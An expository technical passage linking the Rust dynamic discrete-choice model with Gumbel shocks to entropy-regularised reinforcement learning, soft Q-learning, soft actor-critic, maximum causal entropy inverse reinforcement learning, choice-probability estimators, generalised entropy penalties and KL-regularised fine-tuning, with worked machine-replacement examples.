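V_ε(s) = σ H(π(·|s)) + β Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s'|s,a) V_ε(s').

In the entropy-regularised model, V_ε is discounted entropy instead of discounted shocks, but its values are the same. The machine example with σ = 1 gives these figures.

| | Good | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward in a period | −0.431 | −2.553 |
| Average shock, or entropy, in a period | 0.411 | 0.687 |
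| Discounted periods in this state, starting from G | 4.37 | 5.63 |

Multiplying the first row by the last, entry by entry, and summing gives V_r(G) = −16.26. Doing the same with the second row gives V_ε(G) = 5.67, up to rounding. Together they add up to the −10.59 found earlier. The hard rule would have earned −14.21 in rewards alone, so the operator gives up 2.05 in discounted rewards to gain 5.67 from the shocks.

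Starting from W, discounted rewards contribute −17.81 and discounted future shocks contribute 5.87, so the shocks partly offset the disadvantage of a worn machine. Replacing the machine yields 0.396 more in discounted rewards than keeping it but 0.182 less in discounted future shocks, for a net advantage of 0.214.

Rawat and Rust split Q in the same way and use the result in estimation. The equation for V_ε does not contain the reward, so an analyst who knows the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and β can calculate V_ε in units of σ before estimating any costs. Whether the operator receives that 5.67 depends on why the choices vary.

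### Soft Q-learning

Solving the soft Bellman equation directly requires the transition probabilities and a sweep over every state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs neither. The agent takes action a in state s, observes the reward and the next state s', and adjusts one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r(s,a) + β maxₐ' Q(s',a') − Q(s,a) ],

where η is a small step size. A single observed next state can stand in for the transition probabilities because the value of the next state enters Q as a simple average. Over many visits, the observed next states average out correctly.

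The soft version replaces the maximum with the log-sum:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r(s,a) + β σ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/σ) − Q(s,a) ].

Suppose all estimates start at zero, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, and the operator keeps a worn machine. The hard update has a target of −2 and moves the estimate to −0.2. The soft update has a target of −2 + 0.9 log 2 = −1.38 and moves it to −0.138.

The entropy term addresses a weakness of ordinary Q-learning, which converges only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The policy the agent is learning takes one action per state, so the agent has to deviate from it to collect data, often by acting at random a small fraction of the time. In the soft problem, the optimal policy itself tries every action, and it tries the clearly bad ones least. Rawat and Rust write that this resolved the tradeoff between exploring and exploiting, but it did so by changing the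 objective. An operator who learns the soft policy with σ = 1 and cares only about rewards still loses 2.05 from a good start, however long the training lasts.

Haarnoja and colleagues named the method soft Q-learning in 2017 and used neural networks to apply it to simulated robots. Earlier work included a 2016 proof by Roy Fox and colleagues that the soft update is a contraction. Haarnoja and colleagues' convergence theorem covers exact updates to every state and action, which a neural network trained on samples can only approximate.

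Their experiments tested whether an agent that keeps several options open learns better, by comparing soft Q-learning with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns one action for each state. In one task, a swimming snake earned a reward for speed in either direction and a larger one for crossing a finish line ahead of it. The snake ended up swimming forward in all the soft Q-learning runs, but settled on swimming backward in 20 per cent of the DDPG runs. In another task, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages that looked the same at first, but one was blocked. The robot found the open passage in every soft Q-learning run and in 60 per cent of the DDPG runs. A policy trained to run in any direction was also a better starting point for learning to run down a particular corridor than a policy that had settled on one direction.

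These reasons for using entropy to train a machine are not evidence that people value it. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Zeng and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that departing from a uniformly random policy requires effort to process information.

### Soft actor-critic

A robot's joint can apply any torque within a range, and sampling from a softmax over a continuum of actions is difficult. Soft Q-learning trained a second network to produce approximate samples, and its convergence depended on how good they were. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, replaced this with a method based on soft policy iteration, which alternates between two steps:

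- Evaluation: calculate the Q-values of the current policy, counting its future entropy.
- Improvement: replace the policy with the softmax of those Q-values.

Each improvement step raises the value or leaves it unchanged. In the machine example, the method converges very quickly when it starts from a coin toss in both states.

| Policy | Replace in G | Replace in W | V(G), including entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
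| Coin toss | 0.500 | 0.500 | −12.57 |
| After one improvement | 0.109 | 0.475 | −10.69 |
| After two improvements | 0.144 | 0.555 | −10.59 |
| Optimal | 0.144 | 0.553 | −10.59 |

Repeated substitution was still more than 6 away from the correct V(G) after six rounds. Econometricians had the same policy iteration procedure by 2002, when Aguirregabiria and Mira used it to estimate dynamic choice models. Rawat and Rust point out that it is equivalent to solving the soft Bellman equation by Newton's method.

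Soft actor-critic approximates the two steps with neural networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is a policy from a simple family, such as normal distributions. Training moves the actor towards the softmax by reducing the KL divergence between them. Haarnoja and colleagues found that, on the hardest simulated tasks, including a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, soft actor-critic learned faster and performed better in the end than DDPG and other methods of the time. A variant without the entropy term gave much less consistent results across five training runs.

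The experiments also show how differently engineers and econometricians treat σ. The first version of soft actor-critic fixed the entropy weight at 1 and rescaled the rewards, which has the same effect on the policy as changing the weight. If the rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform, and if they were too large, it became nearly deterministic too early and got stuck. After training, the researchers usually removed the randomness by taking the policy's average action, which generally earned more reward.

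Later that year, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) made the adjustment automatic in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The user sets a target for average entropy, and the algorithm raises or lowers σ during training to meet it. They used this version to train a real four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects. In the Rust model, by contrast, σ describes the size of the influences that the analyst cannot see, so the analyst cannot lower it after the data are collected.

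The comparisons from 2017 and 2018 are with competing methods of that period. The entropy-regularised objective is still widely used, especially to model the expert in IRL. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust described the soft Q-learning framework as "now prevalent" in IRL. Belomestny and colleagues adopt the objective partly because it gives each reward a unique optimal policy.

Reinforcement learning has a more mixed record in solving such models. Rawat warned in 2026 that its algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can converge to a poor policy without any sign of a problem. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally does as well or better wherever it is feasible, so an economist with a problem the size of Rust's bus study has little reason to use soft Q-learning. The case for it is much stronger when there are too many states to list, or when a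 simulator is easier to build than a table of transition probabilities.

### Gumbel noise in the estimates

Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) brought the Gumbel distribution back into reinforcement learning in *Extreme Q-Learning*. They describe the Rust model and remark that its results were still largely unknown in their field. In their own method, the Gumbel distribution describes noise in the learning algorithm's estimates of Q. That noise would disappear if the algorithm learned Q perfectly, whereas Rust's shocks would remain because they are part of the decision maker's utility.

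Their argument starts from the ordinary Q-learning update, which takes the largest of several estimates, each with some error. The result is used to make new estimates, which then go through another maximum. The largest of many independent draws from a distribution with a suitable tail is approximately Gumbel, so they expect the errors to take that shape. They measured the errors of soft actor-critic on a simulated running task and found them lopsided and better fit by a Gumbel than by a normal distribution.

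This is weaker support than a theorem would give. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that errors in practice are correlated across states and actions, which the limit result does not allow. They also say that bounded errors have a suitable tail, which is wrong in general. For example, the limiting distribution of the largest of many uniform draws is not Gumbel.

The method itself does not depend on that argument. Given sampled values x, it chooses the number h that minimises the average of

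exp((x − h)/σ) − (x − h)/σ − 1.

Setting the slope with respect to h to zero gives h = σ log( average of exp(x/σ) ), which is the log-sum with an average in place of the sum. For equally frequent values of 2, 1 and 0 with σ = 1, h is 1.309, which equals the log-sum (2.408) minus log 3. As σ grows, h moves towards the mean of the values, and as σ shrinks, towards their maximum.

An algorithm can therefore estimate a soft value from the actions in a fixed dataset, without guessing the value of untried actions. The resulting policy maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the policy that generated the data. On simulated kitchen tasks, Garg and colleagues beat earlier methods by more than 10 points. The exponential makes the method sensitive to outliers, since a single value 10σ above h adds about 22,000 to the loss before averaging. A follow-up, *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by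 Maclaurin Expansion* (2024), uses a series expansion to make training more stable.

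## Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning as estimation of the Rust model

The equivalence theorem takes the reward as given, but an analyst who has only a record of behaviour must infer it. Machine-learning researchers approached that task without Rust's model or its shocks. They started from features, which are known functions f(s,a) that describe taking action a in state s. In the machine example, one feature could equal 1 when the operator replaces the machine and 0 otherwise. Another could equal 1 when the operator keeps a worn machine and 0 otherwise.

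Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s,a), with unknown weights θ. A policy's expected discounted reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. Any policy that matches the demonstrator's totals therefore has the same expected discounted reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. Rawat and Rust trace this result to Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004.

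Many policies can produce the same totals, so something else has to select one. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed taking the policy with the highest causal entropy:

maximise H_c(π) = E_π[ −Σ βᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]
subject to E_π[ Σ βᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) ] = μ,

where μ lists the demonstrator's average totals. The principle comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 for the distribution that assumes least beyond what the data require. The entropy is "causal" because each action's probability depends on the state at that time and never on states still to come.

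Suppose the demonstrator is the operator from the Rust model, with costs of 2 and 3 and σ = 1, who starts with a good machine. The operator's discounted totals are 3.74 replacements and 2.52 periods of keeping a worn machine. If the analyst matches only the replacements, the highest-entropy policy replaces the machine with probability 0.374 whatever its condition. Its causal entropy is 6.61, but it keeps worn machines for 3.52 discounted periods, one more than the operator does. Matching both totals lowers the highest causal entropy to 5.67 and gives the operator's own policy. This problem is so small that only one policy matches both totals. In a large problem with a few features, many policies can match the totals, and the analyst selects the one with the highest causal entropy.

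### From multipliers to the soft Bellman equation

To solve the constrained problem, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each feature total and write θ for the list of multipliers. The Lagrangian is

E_π[ Σ βᵗ ( θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ] − θ·μ.

The last term does not depend on the policy. For fixed θ, the rest is the objective of an entropy-regularised agent with reward θ·f and an entropy weight of 1.

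Suppose the problem ends after period T, and work backwards. In the last period, the policy in state s should maximise Σ π(a|s) [ θ·f(s,a) − log π(a|s) ], since the chance of reaching s multiplies every term and cancels. This is the one-period problem of value plus entropy again, so the best policy is the softmax of θ·f(s,a), and its value is the log-sum. One period earlier, the discounted expectation of that value joins the reward and the same solution applies. For every period t,

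Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s')
V_t(s) = log Σ exp(Q_t(s,a))
π_t(a|s) = exp( Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s) ).

As the horizon lengthens, these become the soft Bellman equation and the dynamic logit with reward θ·f and shock scale σ = 1. The multipliers θ are therefore the coefficients of a linear reward, in units of the shock scale. In the machine example, they are −3 for replacing the machine and −2 for keeping it when it is worn.

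A policy found this way solves the constrained problem. Suppose the softmax policy for some θ matches the totals μ. It maximizes the sum of θ·(the policy's totals) and causal entropy over all policies. The first term is θ·μ for every policy that matches μ, so none of these policies has higher causal entropy than the softmax policy. For the machine, the highest causal entropy among them is V(G) − θ·μ = −10.59 + 16.26 = 5.67.

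Each multiplier also measures how fast the highest attainable causal entropy changes as the total it constrains changes. Requiring 0.01 more discounted replacements, with the other total fixed, would raise that entropy by about 0.03. If the demonstrator never keeps a worn machine, no finite multipliers exist, because a softmax gives every action positive probability. The estimated cost of keeping a worn machine would then grow without limit.

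In practice, the weights are found by search. Rawat and Rust describe Ziebart's algorithm as a backward pass that solves the soft Bellman equation, a forward pass that predicts the totals, and a step that moves θ in the direction of observed minus predicted totals. At θ = 0, the policy replaces the machine with probability one half each period, which gives predicted totals of 5 replacements and 2.25 periods of keeping a worn machine. The first step correctly lowers the weight on replacing, but it wrongly raises the weight on keeping a worn machine, because this policy keeps one less often than the operator does. Once the policy replaces less often, that gap changes sign and the weight falls towards −2. The nested fixed-point estimator has the same structure, solving the Bellman equation again each time it changes θ.

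### Whole trajectories and the taste for gambles

Ziebart and colleagues had published an earlier version in 2008, which maximised entropy over trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions. Without discounting, this version makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its total reward.

To find the policy, let Z(s) be the sum of these weights over all trajectories that start in s. Those that begin with action a and move to s' contribute exp(r(s,a)) p(s'|s,a) Z(s'). Adding them up and writing V for log Z gives

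V(s) = log Σ exp( r(s,a) + log Σ p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')) ),

where the first sum is over actions and the second over next states. In the causal version, the second term in the exponent is the expected next value, Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'). Here it is log E exp(V), which is never smaller and exceeds the expected value whenever the next value is uncertain.

Suppose a decision maker chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that leads to a value of +4 or −4 with equal probability. In the causal version both actions are worth 0, so the decision maker gambles with probability 0.50. In the trajectory version the gamble is worth log(½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴) = 3.31, and the probability of gambling rises to 0.96. An analyst who fitted the trajectory version to someone who gambles half the time would wrongly infer a dislike of gambling worth 3.31.

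The trajectory version goes wrong because it treats luck as something the decision maker can partly choose. Under its distribution, people who take the gamble win 99.97 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust attribute the bias to the inclusion of transition randomness in trajectory entropy, but this explains only part of it. If the odds stayed even and the decision maker just received a bonus for the entropy of the outcome, the gamble would be worth log 2 and the probability of taking it would be 0.67. The rest of the increase in that probability comes from the altered odds.

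With deterministic transitions, log E exp(V) equals V and the two versions agree. Ziebart's 2008 application to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers came close to this case, because the turn a driver chooses reliably determines the next road.

### When matching features is maximum likelihood

Econometricians estimate θ by maximising the likelihood of the observed choices. To compare this with feature matching, take the logarithm of the dynamic logit with σ = 1:

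log π(aₜ|sₜ) = θ·f(sₜ,aₜ) + β E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ] − V(sₜ).

Multiply the equation for period t by βᵗ and add up the periods. If the value of the state that actually followed stands in for the expected next value, +βᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) from one period cancels −βᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) from the next. Only the first value is left:

Σ βᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = θ · (observed discounted totals) − V(s₀).

The slope of V(s₀) with respect to a weight is the policy's expected discounted total of the feature it multiplies, which is why a higher replacement price lowered V(G) by 3.74 times the increase. The slope of the weighted log-likelihood, called the score, is therefore the observed totals minus the predicted ones. It is zero exactly when they match, so the highest-entropy policy that matches the totals is also the maximum-likelihood policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that the two problems are Lagrangian duals with equal optimal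 values.

The derivation relies on three conditions, including the weights βᵗ. Without them, each period contributes βV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) to the sum, which leaves an extra −(1 − β)V for every later state in the record. These terms vanish if β = 1, which requires a finite horizon.

The second condition concerns the error from replacing the expected next value with the realised one. This error averages to zero over many records but not within any particular sample. Zeng and colleagues remove it by maximising the right-hand side of the last equation directly, with V(s₀) calculated from known transition probabilities.

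Finally, the record must last as long as the decision problem. If it stops at period T, a term βᵀV(s_T) remains. With Rust's monthly β of 0.9999, ten years of data contain only 1.2 per cent of the total discounted weight of an infinite horizon, so comparing the observed totals with the model's infinite-horizon totals would be badly misleading. The likelihood of the choices avoids this problem because each choice has a probability however soon the record ends.

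Rust's likelihood gives every choice the same weight. The score of this unweighted likelihood does not in general equal the gap in discounted totals, although Rawat and Rust write that it does. Suppose a commuter chooses between two routes on two days, with β = 0.9 and no effect of the first choice on the second. The commuter takes route A on the first day and route B on the second. The unweighted likelihood is highest when the probability of route A is 0.5. Feature matching requires that probability to equal route A's share of the discounted total, which is 1/1.9, or 0.526. The estimated advantage of route A is therefore 0 under the unweighted likelihood and 0.105 under feature matching.

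If the model is right, both estimators approach the true policy as the number of demonstrations grows, but discounting uses the data less efficiently. With β = 0.9, the 23rd decision counts about a tenth as much as the first, and an infinitely long record estimates a choice frequency about as precisely as 19 equally weighted decisions. In Rust's data, the choice of weights would make almost no difference because β is so close to 1. If the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the two estimators generally converge to different policies even with unlimited data. Feature matching still reproduces the demonstrator's discounted feature totals, while the unweighted likelihood fits the decisions as well as the model allows on average, counting each equally.

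The weighted version has a computational advantage because its objective, θ·μ − V(s₀), is concave in θ. This follows because V(s₀) is the maximum, over all policies, of expressions linear in θ, which makes it convex. A search that keeps increasing the objective therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. Zeng and colleagues note that the unweighted likelihood is not guaranteed to be concave and can be non-concave for one group of buses in Rust's data.

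### Estimating from choice frequencies

Solving the soft Bellman equation for every trial reward is slow when there are many states. In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid this, and Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017) brought the method to robotics in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*. They noticed that Rust's recursion is the one Ziebart had derived in his thesis, so the economists' shortcut also applies to IRL.

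The method first estimates the policy from observed frequencies, π̂(a|s). The average shock behind each choice is then −log π̂(a|s), and the smoothed value satisfies

V(s) = Σ π̂(a|s) [ r(s,a) − log π̂(a|s) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') ].

This equation is linear in V, so a computer can invert one matrix at the start and then only has to multiply by that inverse for each new trial reward.

In the machine example, the costs follow almost immediately from the choice frequencies. Suppose the operator replaces 14.4 per cent of good machines and 55.3 per cent of worn ones. Replacing has the same Q in both states, so V(G) − V(W) is log(0.553/0.144), or about 1.35. The log odds of keeping are 1.79 for a good machine and −0.21 for a worn one. Their difference, 2, is the cost of keeping a worn machine. The replacement price is 1.79 + 0.9 × 1.35, or 3.

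Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, place this shortcut and the full solution in one class of optimisation problems. Every method in the class maximises the likelihood of a softmax policy. They differ in the policy that the Q-values assume for later periods:

- The nested fixed-point estimator and maximum causal entropy IRL assume the softmax policy itself, so they have to solve the soft Bellman equation.
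- Hotz and Miller's estimator assumes the observed frequencies.
- A 2002 estimator by Aguirregabiria and Mira starts from the frequencies, estimates the reward, and repeats the process with the policy that the estimate implies.

Sanghvi and colleagues write the common form without discounting, in which case the likelihood and feature-matching scores agree. They add that discounting changes both the objective and its gradient.

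Both groups timed the methods on standard simulated problems. In the grid problem, an agent crosses a board with obstacles while a random wind sometimes blows it off course. In Objectworld, a neural network has to learn how the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. In MountainCar, a car must climb a hill.

| Test problem | Source | Full solution (seconds) | Frequencies, used once | Frequencies, then repeated |
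|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 128 × 128 | Sharma and colleagues | 15,062 | 3,119 | not tested |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32 | Sharma and colleagues | 9,116 | 1,580 | not tested |
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | Sanghvi and colleagues | 4,196 | 194 | 589 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 | Sanghvi and colleagues | 10,699 | 104 | 341 |

The speed-ups range from 2 to 6 times in Sharma and colleagues' tests and from 7 to 103 times in Sanghvi and colleagues'. But the faster approach needs more data. In one of Sharma and colleagues' Objectworld tests, the full solution matched the expert after about 20 demonstrations, while the frequency method needed about 40. In a grid whose cells shared rewards in blocks, the frequency method caught up only after more than 60 demonstrations.

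Sanghvi and colleagues explain when this matters. With a linear reward, the full solution uses the demonstrations only through the feature totals, which a few demonstrations can estimate well if many states share the same features. The frequency methods need a good estimate of the policy in each state. In a test with three features (path, obstacle and goal), the full solution did much better than the frequency methods when there were few demonstrations. In MountainCar, where every state had its own feature, all the methods did poorly until they had about 400 demonstrations, so the faster frequency methods did no worse than the full solution. An economist with a large panel and a modest number of states therefore has good reason to use frequency methods, while a roboticist with five demonstrations usually does not.

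### Updating the policy and the reward together

Zeng and colleagues avoid the full solution in another way. Their algorithm alternates one soft policy improvement with one small change to the reward in the direction of the feature gap. The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so the measured gap is slightly wrong. But soft policy iteration converges quickly, so the policy stays close to optimal if the reward changes slowly enough.

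They prove that after K rounds the average squared slope of the likelihood is at most of order 1/√K, plus an error from approximating Q. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the first term. If the reward is linear in the features, the likelihood is concave, so a slope of zero marks the best fit, but with a neural-network reward it may mark only a local peak. The constants in the bound grow with the number of states and actions, so the theorem does not explain why the method works in the large problems it was designed for.

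The evidence for those problems is experimental. Zeng and colleagues gave each method five demonstrations of a simulated robot running or walking. With a reward that depended on both state and action, their method reached 86 to 99 per cent of the expert's score on the five robots and scored highest on four of them. Directly copying the expert's actions reached 3 to 16 per cent. In a harder test, they learned a reward from one demonstration by a four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version of the robot. The disabled robot scored 188, which was better than the 156 from the best competing method but well below the 320 from training on the true reward.

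### Estimation without a transition model

All these methods need the transition probabilities or a simulator. With dozens of state variables, estimating the probabilities may be harder than estimating the reward, so Kang and colleagues work directly from observed triples of state, action and next state.

Their criterion is the sum of two terms. The first is the usual negative log-likelihood of the choices, which determines only differences in Q between actions. The second fixes the level of Q by penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation for one "anchor" action in each state, whose true reward the analyst must know.

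Squaring the gap between Q and the reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state overstates this penalty, because the average of that square includes β² times the variance of the next value. If the next value is +4 or −4 with equal probability and β = 0.9, this adds 12.96 even when Q is exactly right. Minimising the average square would therefore favour values that vary too little. Kang and colleagues train a second function to predict the average next value, use it to estimate the variance, and subtract the excess.

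They tested the method on simulated bus engines with 20 mileage levels, using a neural network for Q. They compared it with Rust's estimator, which was given the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward.

| Records of 100 periods | Average error in the reward, Kang and colleagues | Rust's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44% | 3.62% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.71% |
| 5,000 | 0.12% | 0.40% |

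Surprisingly, the neural network does better on average with less information, but the averages give most weight to the states that occur most often, and nearly all the buses in the data had low mileage. Knowing the correct functional form helps most where there are no data. At the tenth mileage level, which never occurred in a sample of 1,000 records, the true reward for keeping the engine was −10. Rust's estimator gave −10.12 and the neural network gave −9.36.

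The stronger case for the new method comes from problems that Rust's estimator cannot handle. Kang and colleagues added irrelevant state variables and did not mark them as irrelevant for the algorithm. The average error was 1.2 per cent with two of these variables and 11.4 per cent with a hundred, where the number of possible states has about 130 digits. Fitting the choices without the Bellman penalty gave errors of 151 and 289 per cent in the same two cases.

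Avoiding a transition model also limits the predictions an analyst can make. Kang and colleagues can predict the response to a new replacement price by changing the estimated reward and solving the problem again from the same observed transitions. If a new engine design changes how fast the buses wear out, those transitions no longer apply, and the analyst needs a transition model.

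## Other shock distributions and the penalties that match them

The entropy bonus matches Gumbel shocks because σH(π) is the largest average gain an operator can get from such shocks while choosing actions with frequencies π. For other shocks, the largest average gain is a different function of π, which takes the place of entropy. An econometrician can therefore replace the Gumbel distribution with a more realistic one and still have the kind of regularised problem that machine-learning researchers solve.

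### From shocks to a penalty

Take a single period in which action a has value v(a). The shocks have finite means and a joint density, but they may be correlated. As before, G(v) is the expected total of the best action, and its slope with respect to v(a) is the probability of choosing a. Define a function of the choice probabilities by

G*(π) = max over v of { Σ π(a) v(a) − G(v) }.

Mathematicians call G* the convex conjugate of G. By definition, G*(π) is at least Σ π(a) v(a) − G(v) for every v, which rearranges to

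Σ π(a) v(a) − G*(π) ≤ G(v) for every π and v.

So an agent without shocks, who receives the average value minus a penalty G*(π), can get at most G(v). The agent gets exactly G(v) by using the choice probabilities of the random-utility model, π_v. To see this, note that Σ π_v(a) u(a) − G(u) is concave in u and has zero gradient at u = v, because the gradient of G there is π_v. Therefore v maximises this expression, and G*(π_v) = Σ π_v(a) v(a) − G(v). Subtracting this penalty from the average value Σ π_v(a) v(a) leaves G(v).

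No other probabilities do as well. If some π also reached G(v), then v would maximise Σ π(a) u(a) − G(u), and the slopes π(a) − π_v(a) would have to be zero. Therefore

G(v) = max over π of { Σ π(a) v(a) − G*(π) },

and the only maximiser is π_v.

Since G(v) is the average value of the chosen action plus its average shock, −G*(π_v) is the chosen action's average shock. Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2016), in *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models*, derive this formula for general shocks. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, call −G* a generalised entropy.

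For mean-zero Gumbel shocks, G is the log-sum-exp, and the logit formula gives v(a) = σ log π(a) + G(v). Substituting this into the definition gives

G*(π) = Σ π(a) [ σ log π(a) + G(v) ] − G(v) = −σH(π),

which is the entropy bonus with its sign reversed.

The earlier example with uniform shocks has a different penalty. The operator there kept the machine with probability p = (d + 2)/4, where d was the advantage of keeping over replacing, and the surplus exceeded the value of replacing by (d + 2)²/8. Since d = 4p − 2, the penalty is

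p(4p − 2) − 2p² = −2p(1 − p).

An agent with no shocks and a bonus of 2p(1 − p) in each period therefore replaces 56.0 per cent of worn machines, the same share as the operator with uniform shocks.

Most shock distributions give no formula for G*, but a computer can find it by matching shocks to actions. Chiong and colleagues draw a large sample of shocks and assign one action to each draw. The assignment must use each action with its observed frequency and make the average shock of the assigned actions as large as possible. This is a linear program, and its multipliers are the values v that would produce those frequencies, up to a common constant. They tested the method on a simulated resource problem with correlated normal shocks and three actions. For the action of extracting everything, the average R² between estimated and true payoffs rose from 0.34 with 100 records of 100 periods to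 0.93 with 1,000 records of 1,000 periods. Being able to choose the distribution thus requires more data, partly because the method does not assume a functional form for the payoffs.

### The dynamic version

Rust's general theorem gives V(s) as the surplus of the choice-specific values. Applying the duality in each state turns this into

V(s) = G(Q(s,·) | s) = max over π(·|s) of { Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − G*(π(·|s) | s) }.

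The first equality is a smoothed Bellman equation for an operator with shocks, and the second is a regularised Bellman equation for an agent without them. Both equations have the same unique solution, so the two models give the same V, Q and policy. The penalty can differ between states if the shock distribution does.

Machine-learning researchers start from the penalty. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) allow any strongly convex penalty, one whose curvature stays above some positive number. They prove that the regularised Bellman update is still a contraction with modulus β and that the optimal policy is unique. If the penalty always lies between L and U, that policy loses at most (U − L)/(1 − β) in ordinary rewards relative to the hard optimum.

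In the machine example, the uniform-shock bonus lies between 0 and 0.5, so the bound on the loss is 5. The actual loss from a good start is 1.48. For the entropy bonus with σ = 1, the bound is 6.93 and the actual loss is 2.05, as found earlier.

*Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) applies the same pairing to drivers' route choices. It also proves a converse, that any finite, continuous and strictly convex penalty has a differentiable surplus function whose slopes are the optimal probabilities. This does not imply that the surplus comes from shocks. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* notes that the slope property follows from conjugacy alone.

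### Nested logit: entropy with groups

Correlated shocks were the remedy for the red bus and the blue bus. In a nested logit, the analyst sorts the actions into groups. Shocks are independent between groups, but any two within a group have correlation 1 − ζ², where ζ lies between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, the surplus is

G(v) = σ log Σ_g ( Σ_{a in g} exp(v(a)/(ζσ)) )^ζ,

where the outer sum runs over groups. Choices within a group follow a softmax with the smaller scale ζσ. The probability of a group, π(g), is proportional to its term in the outer sum. Write π(a|g) for the probability of a once the choice is in group g. Taking logarithms gives

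v(a) = ζσ log π(a|g) + σ log π(g) + G(v),

and averaging over actions gives the generalised entropy:

−G*(π) = σ × (entropy across groups) + ζσ × Σ π(g) × (entropy within g).

When ζ = 1, the two parts add up to ordinary entropy. A smaller ζ reduces the reward for spreading choices among similar options, because their shocks tend to be high or low together, so a person gains less from comparing them.

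Suppose a car, a red bus and a blue bus have equal values. The table shows the probabilities for σ = 1.

| ζ | Car | Each bus | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logit) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.881 |
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

In a dynamic model, the surplus also affects earlier choices. When all ten options had independent shocks, the traveller choosing between a road to a single option and a road to ten took the second with odds of 7.9 to 1. If the ten are near-copies with ζ = 0.2, the stop that offers them is worth 0.2σ log 10 instead of σ log 10, and the odds fall to 1.5 to 1.

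Fosgerau and colleagues interpret the nested penalty as a cost of information. Their decision maker does not know what the options are worth and incurs this cost to find out. Learning about one option in a group also helps the decision maker learn about the others. In their simulation, five options have random payoffs with the same distribution, three in one group and two in another. With the ordinary entropy penalty, the decision maker picks the best option 28 per cent of the time. With the nested penalty and ζ = 0.5, this rises to 35 per cent, and the decision maker chooses each option in the larger group more often than each option in the smaller one (22 per cent against 17).

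The success rate is higher mostly because the information cost is lower. When ζ is the same in every group, the nested cost is a weighted average of the information that the choice of an option carries about payoffs, with weight ζ, and the information that the choice of a group carries about them, with weight 1 − ζ. The choice of a group never carries more information than the choice of an option, so the nested cost of any given pattern of choices is never higher than its cost under ordinary entropy, and is usually lower.

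### Shifted shocks and a reference policy

Now keep the Gumbel shocks independent but give them different means. If the shock for each action rises by m(a), the surplus at v becomes the old surplus at v + m, and the penalty becomes G*(π) − Σ π(a) m(a). Choose m(a) = σ log π₀(a|s), where π₀ is a fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability. The penalty is then

σ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) − σ Σ π(a|s) log π₀(a|s) = σ KL(π, π₀),

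where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π₀. The soft Bellman equation and the policy become

V(s) = σ log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/σ)
π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ ).

The agent stays close to the reference policy π₀ when σ is large and moves towards the hard optimum when σ is small. If π₀ replaces 10 per cent of good machines and 90 per cent of worn ones, then with σ = 1 the agent replaces 2.2 per cent of good machines and 93.1 per cent of worn ones. V for a good machine is −14.81, between the value of −15.24 under π₀ and the hard optimum of −14.21. V cannot be lower than the value under π₀, because copying π₀ incurs no penalty, and it cannot exceed the hard optimum, because the penalty is never negative.

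A uniform reference policy gives almost the same model as the entropy bonus. The penalty is σ log n minus the entropy bonus, where n is the number of actions in the state. If n is the same in every state, the σ log n term has no effect on behaviour. If n varies, the agent no longer favours states just because they offer more options. The traveller who took the road to two options 65 per cent of the time would now take each road half the time.

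The reference policy can change. Geist and colleagues analyse algorithms that penalise each new policy for its distance from the previous one. The penalty discourages large changes at each step, but the sequence of policies can still approach the optimum of the original problem. In the standard model of rational inattention, the reference probabilities are the decision maker's average choice frequencies, so they are part of the solution.

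Pitis noted in 2026 that the reference-policy version is also the usual objective for fine-tuning language models on human feedback. The reference is the model before fine-tuning, and the reward is a score from a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses. Training maximises the score minus σ times the divergence from the reference. If the reference gives one response a probability of 20 per cent and another 1 per cent, but the second scores 3 points higher, they end up about equally likely when σ = 1. With σ = 0.5, the second ends up about 20 times as likely as the first. Only the ratio of the score to σ matters, so tuning both the scale of the reward and the weight on the penalty is redundant, as Pitis points out.

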